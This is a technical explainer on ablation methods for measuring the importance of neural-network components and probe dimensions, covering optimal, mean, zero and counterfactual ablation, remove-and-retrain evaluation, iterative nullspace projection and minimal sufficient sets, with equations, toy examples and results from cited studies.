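Li and Janson judge a component's importance by how well the model could have done without it. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm the output. The first is deletion, where the readout loses the information that the original value carried. The second is what they call spoofing, where the new value inserts misleading information. It may make the model treat the input as a different one, or conflict with the other dimensions and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

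They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

The same split applies to the probe above. Losing the information in $x_1$ accounts for 0.33, and resampling adds another 0.43 because half of the time it supplies the value for the wrong label. The entire gap of 3.87 for zeroing $x_2$ comes from misleading information, since there was no information to delete.

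Optimal ablation tries to isolate deletion by choosing the constant that does the least damage. The proof that no other total ablation has a smaller gap is short. Let

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\,L\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

be the gap when the constant $a$ replaces the dimension, and let $A$ be any replacement that is independent of the input. $A$ can be fixed, like zero, or random, like a resampled value. Because of the independence, the inputs for which $A$ happens to equal $a$ have the same distribution as all the others, so the average loss on them is $g(a)$. The gap for $A$ is the average of these values:

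$$\text{gap}(A) = \mathbb{E}_A\,[g(A)] \ \ge\ \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

Zero, mean and resample ablation can't have a smaller gap than the optimal constant, because an average can't be smaller than the smallest value that goes into it. This proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement value depends on the input.

Total ablations all remove everything the dimension conveyed about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any excess over the optimal gap to misleading information. The optimal gap can include some too, because no constant can represent "unknown" when every possible value of a dimension is a strong signal for some kind of input. They concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is the correct one, so the proof shows which gap is smallest but not that it is the right one to use.

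For a linear readout, the mean is often good enough. Replacing $h_i$ with $a$ changes the result by $w_i(a-h_i)$, and the average square of this change is smallest when $a$ is the mean. For a nonlinear readout, the mean can be a poor choice. Suppose $h$ is −3 or 3 equally often and the readout computes $\lvert h\rvert$, which is always 3. The mean is 0, a value that $h$ never takes, and using it changes the output to 0. Replacing $h$ with the constant 3 or with a resampled value leaves the output at 3.

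### Results on GPT-2 small and later tests

Li and Janson tested the methods in 2024 on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the recipient's name. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feedforward blocks in turn. To find each optimal constant, they started from the mean and adjusted it by gradient descent. The counterfactual sentences had other names chosen at random. The table also includes counterfactual mean ablation, which uses the average over all the counterfactual sentences.

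| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap. By Li and Janson's reasoning, misleading information caused the other 89% or so of the damage measured by zero ablation. GPT-2 is an unfavourable case for zero ablation, though, because its mean activations are often far from zero. The share of damage caused by misleading information could be smaller in a model such as Llama.

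The ranking of the components changed too. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the earlier measures because it leaves most of the sentence intact. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is itself imperfect, so a high correlation with it doesn't prove that a ranking is correct. Optimal and counterfactual ablation also disagree strongly about some components. Their gaps are close for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap.

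Li and Janson then searched for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. When they kept 1,000 of the 32,491 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

A later comparison was less favourable. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used a gradient method to find circuits with three kinds of replacement in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside language models. Across many circuit sizes, they measured the distance between each circuit's behaviour and the full model's, with 0 as a perfect match. For the same indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the distance was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In the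 larger Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the three distances were closer together, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16.

This test favoured counterfactual ablation because Mueller and colleagues also used counterfactual values to evaluate the circuits, and they say they expected the result for this reason. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method's scores separated the true connections from the rest. The order was different there: the mean scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73, where 1 is perfect. These differences are small, but they do not support the idea that counterfactual values are always best.

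The test of optimal ablation was also incomplete. Li and Janson optimised the constants together with the circuit, but Mueller and colleagues found that this required too much computation and fixed the constants in advance. Even with the constants fixed, the method took too long to run on their larger models.

### A constant fitted to the task

An optimised constant carries information about the task, though none about the current input. Suppose 90% of the inputs to the example probe have the label "+". The best constant for $x_1$ is then about 0.71, which makes the probe always output "+". It is therefore right 90% of the time, even though it can no longer distinguish between inputs. The mean, 0.8, has the same effect, so this problem is not specific to optimisation. Zero makes the probe always output "−", and its accuracy falls to 10%.

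In a large network, fitted replacement values can do more than reflect which answer is common. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, observe that replacing a component with its mean is the same as replacing it with a bias, a constant added to the model's hidden state. Choosing that bias by gradient descent trains the model slightly, so part of a circuit's performance may come from the constants around it. Testing the constants on new inputs would guard against chance patterns, but it would not rule out this contribution.

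Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But models contain some redundancy. For example, Shilov and colleagues found six interchangeable neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. It is hard to say how complex a task must be for the concern not to apply.

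A frozen linear probe leaves much less room for fitting. The constants affect the result only through the sum $\sum_i w_i a_i$, however many dimensions the researcher replaces, so choosing 5,000 constants amounts to choosing one new threshold.

### Removing a few components or keeping a few

The choice of replacement often matters little when researchers remove only a few components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. This difference is smaller than the spread between random samples of the problems.

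The replacement value can matter a great deal when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven points of each other when used to remove the components that a method had identified. Keeping only those components preserved 33% of the predictions when the rest were replaced with zeros, but 3% when they were replaced with resampled values.

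Zero ablation gave the better result here for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Some of the other components lower the predicted word's score, so zeroing them can raise that score above its level in the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) contains a similar warning. Keeping one set of attention heads in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and zeroing the others preserved 69.9% of the model's accuracy, but zeroing only that set lowered accuracy by just 5.6%. High accuracy with only the chosen heads may therefore mean that the other heads were redundant or had been interfering.

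García-Carrasco and colleagues could remove more of GPT-2 small with mean ablation than with zero ablation when they extracted circuits from it. Working from the last layer to the first, they ablated each component and removed it permanently if the KL divergence from the original predictions rose by less than a set threshold. On one task, predicting the third letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO", zero ablation let them remove only about 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, a model with just two attention heads and all of its feedforward blocks was 33% smaller and still got every test case right. Removing feedforward blocks as well gave a model that was 66% smaller and 83.6% accurate. They think zeros are more likely than means to give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive, so the search has to keep more of the model.

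A linear probe shows why zeros can help in one case and hurt in another. If $R$ is the set of removed dimensions, $\mu_i$ is the mean of dimension $i$ and $\delta_i(x)$ is its deviation, zeroing the set changes the probe's result by

$$-\sum_{i\in R} w_i\mu_i \;-\; \sum_{i\in R} w_i\delta_i(x)$$

Mean ablation causes only the second change. The first is the same for every input, so it acts as a threshold shift that can favour either label. This shift can be large when $R$ contains thousands of dimensions. Aviss's reduction to 107 dimensions zeroes all the others, so its result would include any such shift.

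The choice of replacement can change which attribution method does best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods did well with counterfactual values but much less well with zeros.

### Inputs unlike those in training

Ablation can also cause a distribution shift, in which the readout receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Some researchers object that one then can't tell whether the shift or the lost information lowered performance. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, arguing that the cause is not in doubt for a single trained model, because the researcher replaced some features and the prediction changed.

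Their own objection is that training data doesn't settle how a model responds to inputs unlike any it has seen. That response depends heavily on the model's design, its training settings and the random numbers that set its starting weights, but people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data.

In the constant-offset example, $x_2$ is always 20 in the training data, so every probe of the form $2x_1 + w x_2 - 20w$ gives the same results on that data. With $w = 0.5$, zeroing $x_2$ makes every prediction "−". With $w = -0.5$ it makes every prediction "+", and with $w = 0$ it has no effect. The training data don't determine $w$, so the ablation score of $x_2$ depends on the starting weights and on any penalty used in training.

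Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from the input of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on each of two classification tasks and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They removed the same words with each method, and took higher accuracy as a sign that the input was less unusual for the model. The two best methods were replacing each removed word with BERT's special mask token and blocking all attention to the word. Replacing the word's vector with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask token.

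Averaging predictions over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising if the only problem with ablated inputs is that they look unnatural. A possible explanation, based on Li and Janson's distinction, is that a plausible word can still add misleading information.

These experiments concern words in the input, and the idea of an unusual input is harder to apply to hidden dimensions. Li and Janson note that one can usually predict a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that would never occur naturally, even if the new value is common by itself. They care whether the later computation responds to the new value as if it carried information. Hase and colleagues instead change the model by including inputs with missing words in its training.

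## Zeroing a frozen readout versus retraining it

Retraining a readout on ablated inputs removes the distribution shift, because the readout is then trained and tested on the same kind of input. But retraining also changes the weights, so the result describes a new readout instead of the original one.

### The two procedures

Testing a frozen probe takes four steps:

1. Train the probe on intact hidden states and fix its weights.
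2. Choose which dimensions to remove and what to put in their place.
3. Make the replacement in the test inputs.
4. Run the same probe on these inputs and record how far its performance falls.

Refitting takes five:

1. Train a probe on intact hidden states and record its performance on test inputs.
2. Choose the dimensions and the replacement values, using only the training inputs.
3. Make the replacement in both the training and the test inputs.
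4. Train a new probe from scratch on the ablated training inputs.
5. Run the new probe on the ablated test inputs and record how far it falls short of the original.

The frozen drop shows how much the trained weights rely on the removed dimensions. The refitted drop shows how much performance a new probe of the same kind does not recover when trained on the remaining dimensions. Aviss's reduction to 107 dimensions uses the frozen procedure.

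Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $\theta_R$ the weights of the new probe, $h$ the intact hidden states, $h_R$ the ablated ones and $P$ the performance. Then

$$\text{frozen drop} = P(\theta, h) - P(\theta, h_R)$$

$$\text{refitted drop} = P(\theta, h) - P(\theta_R, h_R)$$

The difference between the two drops is $P(\theta_R, h_R) - P(\theta, h_R)$, the performance that retraining recovers. It should not be negative, because retraining searches for the weights that do best on the ablated inputs, and the old weights are among the candidates. This holds exactly for the training loss, provided the search succeeds and there is no penalty on the weights. On test data, the difference can be negative.

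Refitting a linear probe also makes it irrelevant whether a dimension is set to zero or to its mean. Replacing dimension $i$ with a constant $a$ adds $w_i a$ to every sum, and a new probe can shift its threshold by the same amount. In the earlier example $2x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 10$, zeroing the constant $x_2$ cut the frozen probe's accuracy by half. A new probe trained with $x_2$ at zero can compute $2x_1$ and get every label right.

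### Reading the two drops together

In the table's examples, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 equally often, and the number $n$ takes the same two values but is unrelated to $y$. The original probe reads only the first dimension in each example.

| Frozen drop | Refitted drop | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | $h = (y, n)$, remove the first dimension | The probe relied on the dimension, and a new probe can't replace it |
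| Large | Small | $h = (y, y)$, remove the first dimension | The probe relied on the dimension, but a new probe can do without it |
| Small | Small | $h = (y, n)$, remove the second dimension | Neither probe needs the dimension |
| Small | Large | None, if training succeeds | Something probably went wrong in refitting |

Large drops in performance with both the frozen and the retrained readout are the best evidence that the removed dimensions carried information found nowhere else. This evidence applies only to the kind of probe used. If both probes are linear, the remaining dimensions may still hold the label in a form that no linear probe can read.

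A large frozen drop with a small refitted drop can occur because the label is stored in duplicate, as in $h = (y, y)$, or because the replacement value distorted the original probe's output, as with the constant $x_2$. Repeating the frozen test with means instead of zeros can help distinguish these causes. The drop disappears in the $x_2$ example but remains in the duplicate example, because the mean of $y$ is already zero.

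The removed dimensions can carry information even if performance drops little under both zeroing and retraining. If $h = (y, y)$ and the original probe uses only the first copy of the label $y$, removing the second copy causes no drop in either procedure, although that copy determines the label completely. Training a probe on the removed dimensions alone would reveal this.

When the frozen drop is small and the refitted drop is large, the remaining dimensions must still hold the information, since the old weights extract it. The new probe may have had too few training examples or stopped training early. In a deep network, a feature might also help the network find a good solution during training, even though the finished network no longer needs it.

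### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used retraining to test importance scores for image classifiers, in a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They scored every pixel of every image with the method being tested, then replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour value in both the training and the test images. They then trained a new network on the modified images, starting from random weights. The lower its accuracy, the better the scores had identified the informative pixels. ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, whereas the equivalent test for a linear probe needs only one extra fit per ablation.

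To test how much retraining matters, one experiment replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, network frozen | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, network retrained | 63.53% |

The drop is about 76 points without retraining and about 13 with it, so retraining recovers about 63 points. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a large drop without retraining may be due to distribution shift rather than lost information.

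However, the comparison doesn't measure how many of those 63 points were due to the shift, because a retrained network can also learn to use pixels or patterns that the original ignored, just as a new probe uses the second copy when $h = (y, y)$.

They also tested the two procedures on artificial data, where the correct ranking is known. Each example has 16 inputs, of which only the first four depend on the label:

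$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here $z$ determines the label, $\eta$ is strong noise shared by all 16 inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is weak noise that differs from input to input. The vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries. Hooker and colleagues removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A frozen linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. The retrained models lost no accuracy until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained.

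They treat the frozen result as an incorrect assessment of the ranking. It is incorrect if the ranking is meant to find inputs that carry information about the label. But the frozen model can use the other 12 inputs, which contain the same noise $\eta$, to subtract that noise from the informative four. The frozen result may well be right about which inputs that model relied on.

With retraining, three common gradient-based methods did worse than random removal on all three real-image datasets, at every removal level from 10% to 90%. The same methods seemed to work without retraining. Two others, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both combine 15 importance maps calculated from noisy copies of the image.

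Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose importance scores they are testing. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of some information is removed, so they measure it at several levels of removal, where a sudden drop can reveal such copies. If accuracy falls, they consider it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model.

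### Better scores with less information

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) dispute that last inference in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They show that an importance map can get a better ROAR score after a step that adds no information about the model.

Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let $X$ be the input, $A$ its importance scores, and $Z$ the trained model together with the method that produced the scores. Let $\tilde A$ be the scores after a processing step that uses only $A$ and perhaps some random numbers. Then

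$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality puts no limit on the ROAR score, which depends on how much the remaining inputs reveal about the label.

In a two-input example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent coin flips, and the label is $X_1$. $Z$ decides at random which input gets a score of 2 and which gets 1, and ROAR removes the input with the higher score. $X_1$ remains in half of the cases, so the best retrained model averages 75% accuracy. The processing step then adds the two scores, gives the total of 3 to $X_1$ and gives slightly less to $X_2$. ROAR therefore always removes $X_1$, and accuracy falls to 50%. Lower accuracy counts as an improvement in the scores under ROAR, but the scores are now the same whatever $Z$ is, so they contain no information about the model.

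To test whether this happens in practice, Song and colleagues blurred importance maps with two filters. They made 81 comparisons for each filter, covering three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. A filter that takes the maximum of neighbouring values improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons, and a Gaussian blur improved it in 76. For ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to reduce distortions, the counts were 76 and 78. Some of the improvements were small, and results from the same dataset are not independent, but the consistent results still suggest that blurring tends to improve both scores.

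Blurring an attribution map makes the removed pixels clump together, which makes their loss harder to compensate for. When the missing pixels are scattered, their surviving neighbours still show roughly what was there. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71.0% after removing half of the pixels at random, but 28.2% after removing a single random rectangle of the same area. With 90% removed, the accuracies were 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither kind of removal uses the model. Across datasets and removal levels, a straight-line fit on the blurriness of the map explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. Song and colleagues recommend reporting blurriness alongside ROAR scores and not ranking methods by ROAR alone.

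Hidden dimensions have no spatial neighbours, so blurring has no direct equivalent for them, but correlated dimensions could cause a similar bias. When dimensions are removed in ranked order, refitted accuracy will fall sooner if the ranking puts whole groups of near-copies at the top than if it takes one member from each group, whether or not the original probe used any of those dimensions.

### When removal creates a clue

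Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, think instead that some of the importance scores with poor ROAR results are good and that the test underestimates them. A trained model doesn't necessarily use every informative feature, so removing the ones it does use can still leave a retrained model with many to learn from. They identify one main cause, which they call the "sign issue".

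Importance scores can be negative when a feature counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores remain. Suppose a dataset has two classes, A and B, with ten images each. A stroke occurs in nine images of class B and three of class A, so it lowers the probability that an image belongs to class A from 50% to 25%. ROAR removes the stroke from the class B images, where it is strong evidence for the label, but leaves it in the class A images, where it is evidence against the label. Every image that still has the stroke now belongs to class A, so the retrained network can learn to use the stroke as evidence for class A.

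A feature can get a negative attribution score for a class that it supports. Suppose it raises the raw score of the correct class by 1 and that of the only competing class by 2. If the two classes are tied without the feature, adding it lowers the probability of the correct class from 50% to 27%.

Cai and colleagues propose ranking features by the absolute value of their scores, or keeping the highest-scoring features and removing the rest. They also suggest retraining only the classification head, the network's last layer, on a tenth of the data. This ties the result more closely to the original network, and they estimate it is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

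The table gives accuracies after removing 90% of the features, ranked either at random or by integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

| Procedure | Better result | MNIST: random, integrated gradients | CIFAR-10: random, integrated gradients | STL10: random, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove highest scores, retrain everything (ROAR) | Lower | 78.6%, 97.0% | 63.3%, 79.5% | 60.2%, 60.7% |
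| Keep highest scores, retrain everything | Higher | 78.6%, 99.0% | 63.3%, 83.9% | 60.2%, 72.0% |
| Keep highest scores, retrain the head | Higher | 32.9%, 96.5% | 19.1%, 31.6% | 15.3%, 36.3% |
| Remove largest absolute scores, retrain the head | Lower | 32.9%, 11.4% | 19.1%, 19.7% | 15.3%, 13.2% |

On all three datasets, integrated gradients looks worse than random with ROAR but better than random when the same scores decide which features to keep. When features are removed by the absolute size of their scores, it also looks better than random on two datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it is no better than random at this level.

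The explanation of the sign issue is convincing, but the case for the new procedures is weaker. Cai and colleagues support the procedures by noting that integrated gradients outperforms two simpler methods, as theory led them to expect. If we trust the procedures because they confirm that expectation, their results can't then provide much independent support for it. On a larger image transformer, integrated gradients did about as well as random even in the new procedures. Cai and colleagues attribute this to integrated gradients rather than the procedures, and offer two possible reasons why its path of gradients could fail.

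Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping features, in an appendix, and found that this barely distinguished one method from another. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison mixed methods that give signed scores with methods that give only positive ones. They argue that the sign issue affects ROAR only with signed scores, so the mix exaggerated the differences ROAR found and made keeping features look uninformative by comparison.

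The sign issue arises only when researchers remove different features from different inputs. If they remove the same hidden dimensions from every input, a feature disappears from both classes or from neither, so its absence can't indicate the class. The more general problem remains, because retraining can still draw on information the original readout never used.

### Refitting after removing one direction

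Retraining only the classification head is much like fitting a new linear probe to the last hidden state of a frozen network. Jiang uses such a probe to check whether an ablation inside a network removed what it was supposed to remove.

The ablation in question removes a *direction*, a weighted combination of dimensions, instead of a single dimension. If $w$ is a list of weights scaled to length 1, removing its direction from the hidden state $h$ gives

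$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot w = 2$ and $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. A probe with weights $w$ outputs zero on $h'$. Zeroing the first dimension is the special case $w = (1, 0)$.

Researchers often train a probe, remove its direction while the network runs, and measure how well the network still does its task. They treat a large drop in performance as evidence that the network needs the probed information, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both inferences assume that removing the direction removes the information, which is false in Jiang's example $h = (y, y)$.

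Jiang tested the assumption on 60 small networks, with four training runs for each combination of five designs and three tasks. Each network had four layers and 128 dimensions per layer. The designs included transformers and Mamba, a type of network that updates a running state as it reads. The tasks were parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even), combining permutations of three objects, and tracking the depth of nested brackets.

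In 58 of the 60 cases, removing one direction changed the accuracy of a new probe by no more than 0.02. In one example, from the last layer of Mamba on parity, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. A probe that distinguishes several classes reads several directions, but accuracy also recovered with new probes when Jiang removed all of those directions at once.

On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced the networks' task accuracy by close to a third, but probes trained after the removal read depth as well as before. With the rest of the network as the frozen readout, the frozen drop was large and the refitted drop was small. The networks were sensitive to losing that direction, but the experiment can't show whether they would fail without information about depth, because that information was still present.

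A small loss in accuracy can also be uninformative when the ablation barely changes the hidden states. Jiang trains probes on rescaled dimensions and then converts their weights back to the original scale, which gives extra weight to dimensions that hardly vary. For a pretrained Mamba model on parity, the resulting direction carried no more of the variation in the hidden states than a random direction did. Removing it therefore changed the hidden states very little, and task accuracy fell by 0.02%.

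### Iterative nullspace projection

If information survives the removal of one direction, the obvious next step is to keep going. Iterative nullspace projection, which Jiang credits to Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), does this as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden states.
2. Remove the probe's direction from all the hidden states.
3. Train a new probe on what is left.
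4. Repeat the removal and the training until no new probe does better than chance, or until the number of removed directions reaches a set limit.

The removed directions span a *subspace*, the set of all their weighted combinations. If the last probe performs at chance, no linear probe of the same kind should predict the label from what remains better than chance.

With $h = (y, y)$, the number of rounds depends on the first probe. If it uses only the first copy, removing both takes two rounds, one for each copy. If it weights both copies equally, then $w = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(h \cdot w)\,w = (y, y)$, so one round removes both. The number of directions therefore doesn't always equal the number of copies in the hidden state.

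In amnesic probing, which Jiang attributes to Elazar and colleagues (2021), researchers also test the network by deleting the whole subspace while the network runs and measuring how much worse it does its task. They refit the probes to check that the information is gone, but keep the later layers frozen to measure how its removal affects performance.

Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they encode. Jiang therefore also deletes random subspaces with the same number of directions, and reports relative losses:

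$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

A loss of 0 means the network is unaffected, and a loss of 1 means it does no better than chance. The table shows averages over four training runs. Pythia-160M is a pretrained transformer with 160 million parameters, and Mamba-130M has 130 million. Jiang fine-tuned both on the tasks.

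| Network and task | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, parity | 96 of 128 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 of 128 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 32 of 128 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 140 of 768 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 255 of 768 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 of 768 | 0.918 | 0.418 |
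| Mamba-130M, brackets | 256 of 768 | 0.713 | 0.103 |

The random control matters most on the bracket task. Removing the 100 tested directions from the small transformer does severe damage, but removing 100 random directions does more than half as much. The difference between tested and random directions is much clearer when only 32 are removed.

On parity, the two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, while removing random subspaces had almost no effect. With losses of this size, a model that starts at 98% on a task with two possible answers would fall to about 64% or 55%. Removing a single direction had lowered Pythia's performance on this task by at most 3.6% and Mamba's by almost nothing, so the usual single-direction experiment would have suggested that neither model relied on the information the probe decoded.

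These figures are averages over very different runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. The removal was also incomplete. New probes still reached an average accuracy of 0.54 on Pythia and 0.64 on Mamba, where chance is 0.5, and only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs across both tasks reached chance before the limit of 256 directions. Jiang therefore regards the losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete removal.

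The random subspaces match the deleted ones in size but not necessarily in how much of the hidden states' variation they account for. For single directions, Jiang also matched the controls on variation, and removing those controls did almost no damage. For whole subspaces, some of the extra loss could come from removing more of the signal in general.

The contrast with single directions is also less certain for the small networks. In Jiang's main text, removing one direction lowers performance by between 0 and 4.9% on parity and permutations, but an appendix gives average drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity. If the appendix is right, removing one direction had already revealed some dependence in these networks. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that new probes recover after the removal.

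One small Mamba network behaved differently from the rest. Removing 23 directions brought new probes down to 0.514, close to chance, yet the network solved the parity task as well as before. By the logic of amnesic probing, it did not need parity in a linearly readable form at that layer. This is strange because the layer was the last of four, so the network had very little computation left to recover parity from another form. Jiang doesn't draw a conclusion from this single run.

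The layer where a probe reads a property best can differ from the layer where removing the probe's direction does the most damage. In Mamba-130M, probes read bracket depth most accurately in the last layer (99.0% accuracy), but removing the direction there reduced performance by only 0.67%. The same kind of removal four layers earlier reduced it by 46%. Pythia showed a similar pattern. Because these tests remove single directions, they measure how fragile each layer is and can't establish where the network needs the information.

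Even complete removal by this method eliminates only what a linear probe can read. In the earlier example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each +1 or −1, and the label is "+" exactly when they are equal. No linear probe on these two dimensions can separate the classes, so the process can stop without removing anything that matters, while a nonlinear readout could still get every label right. Jiang compared linear probes with small nonlinear probes and found that the nonlinear ones gained at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers of interest. But that comparison used intact hidden states, so it doesn't rule out a nonlinear trace after the removal. There is no general remedy yet. Jiang cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) in which a method that blocked one type of nonlinear probe failed to protect against another.

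## Minimal sufficient sets and the greedy search for them

Iterative nullspace projection removes directions until new probes fail. Researchers can also find a small sufficient set of dimensions by removing others for as long as a result holds.

### Definitions

Whether a set of dimensions is sufficient depends on three choices:

- the criterion, such as "accuracy stays at 95% or more" or "every prediction stays the same"
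- the value that replaces each removed dimension
- the inputs on which researchers check the criterion

Once these are fixed, let $\Phi(S)$ be true if the criterion holds when only the dimensions in the set $S$ keep their own values.

| Term | Condition on $S$ |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | $\Phi(S)$ is true |
| Locally minimal | $S$ is sufficient, but removing any single dimension makes it insufficient |
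| Subset-minimal | $S$ is sufficient, but none of its proper subsets is |
| Minimum | $S$ is sufficient, and no sufficient set has fewer dimensions |

A minimum set is always subset-minimal, and a subset-minimal set is always locally minimal, but neither statement holds in reverse. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a toy network of six components. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ are 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are equal, and $v_6$ is always 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1, so its output equals $x_2$. Removing a component sets it to 0, and the output must still equal $x_2$ for all four input combinations.

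| Set | Locally minimal? | Subset-minimal? | Minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | Yes | No, since $v_1$ alone is sufficient | No |
| $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $\{v_1\}$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, the components $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other, so removing only one of them ruins the output, but removing both does not. Testing one component at a time can't reveal that both can be removed together.

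Hadad and colleagues also measured how much sufficiency depends on the inputs. They removed neurons or filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) from image classifiers one at a time, keeping each removal that left the outputs within a fixed tolerance. One version checked the tolerance only on sampled images. The other used a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network, to check every input within a small distance of those images. Both versions replaced the removed parts with zeros.

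| Dataset | Parts kept, sampled check | Sampled-check sets that held for all nearby inputs | Parts kept, proven check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

More than half of the sets that were sufficient on the sampled images failed for some nearly identical image. Keeping up to three more parts on average prevented this, but the proofs took 3 to 50 minutes per set, while sampling took less than a second.

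The replacement value matters in the same way. In a separate experiment, only 38% to 58% of the sets that were sufficient when the other inputs were set to zero stayed sufficient throughout a range of realistic replacement values. For sets found using mean values instead of zeros, the share was 33% to 63%.

In the earlier example, the replacement values made a probe always output "+", so even the empty set would be sufficient under a criterion of 90% accuracy. A report of a small set, such as Aviss's 107 of 5,376 dimensions, therefore means little unless it includes the criterion, the replacement value and the inputs.

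### Several minimal sets for one result

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gives an example that works like the earlier OR. A model takes two integers and outputs 2 if both are zero or negative, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2), either integer alone guarantees the output 1, so there are two minimal sets.

The number of minimal sets can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. If each of 20 dimensions adds 1 to a probe's sum and the criterion is a sum of at least 10, every set of 10 dimensions is sufficient and no smaller set is. This gives 184,756 minimal sets, all of them minimum sets.

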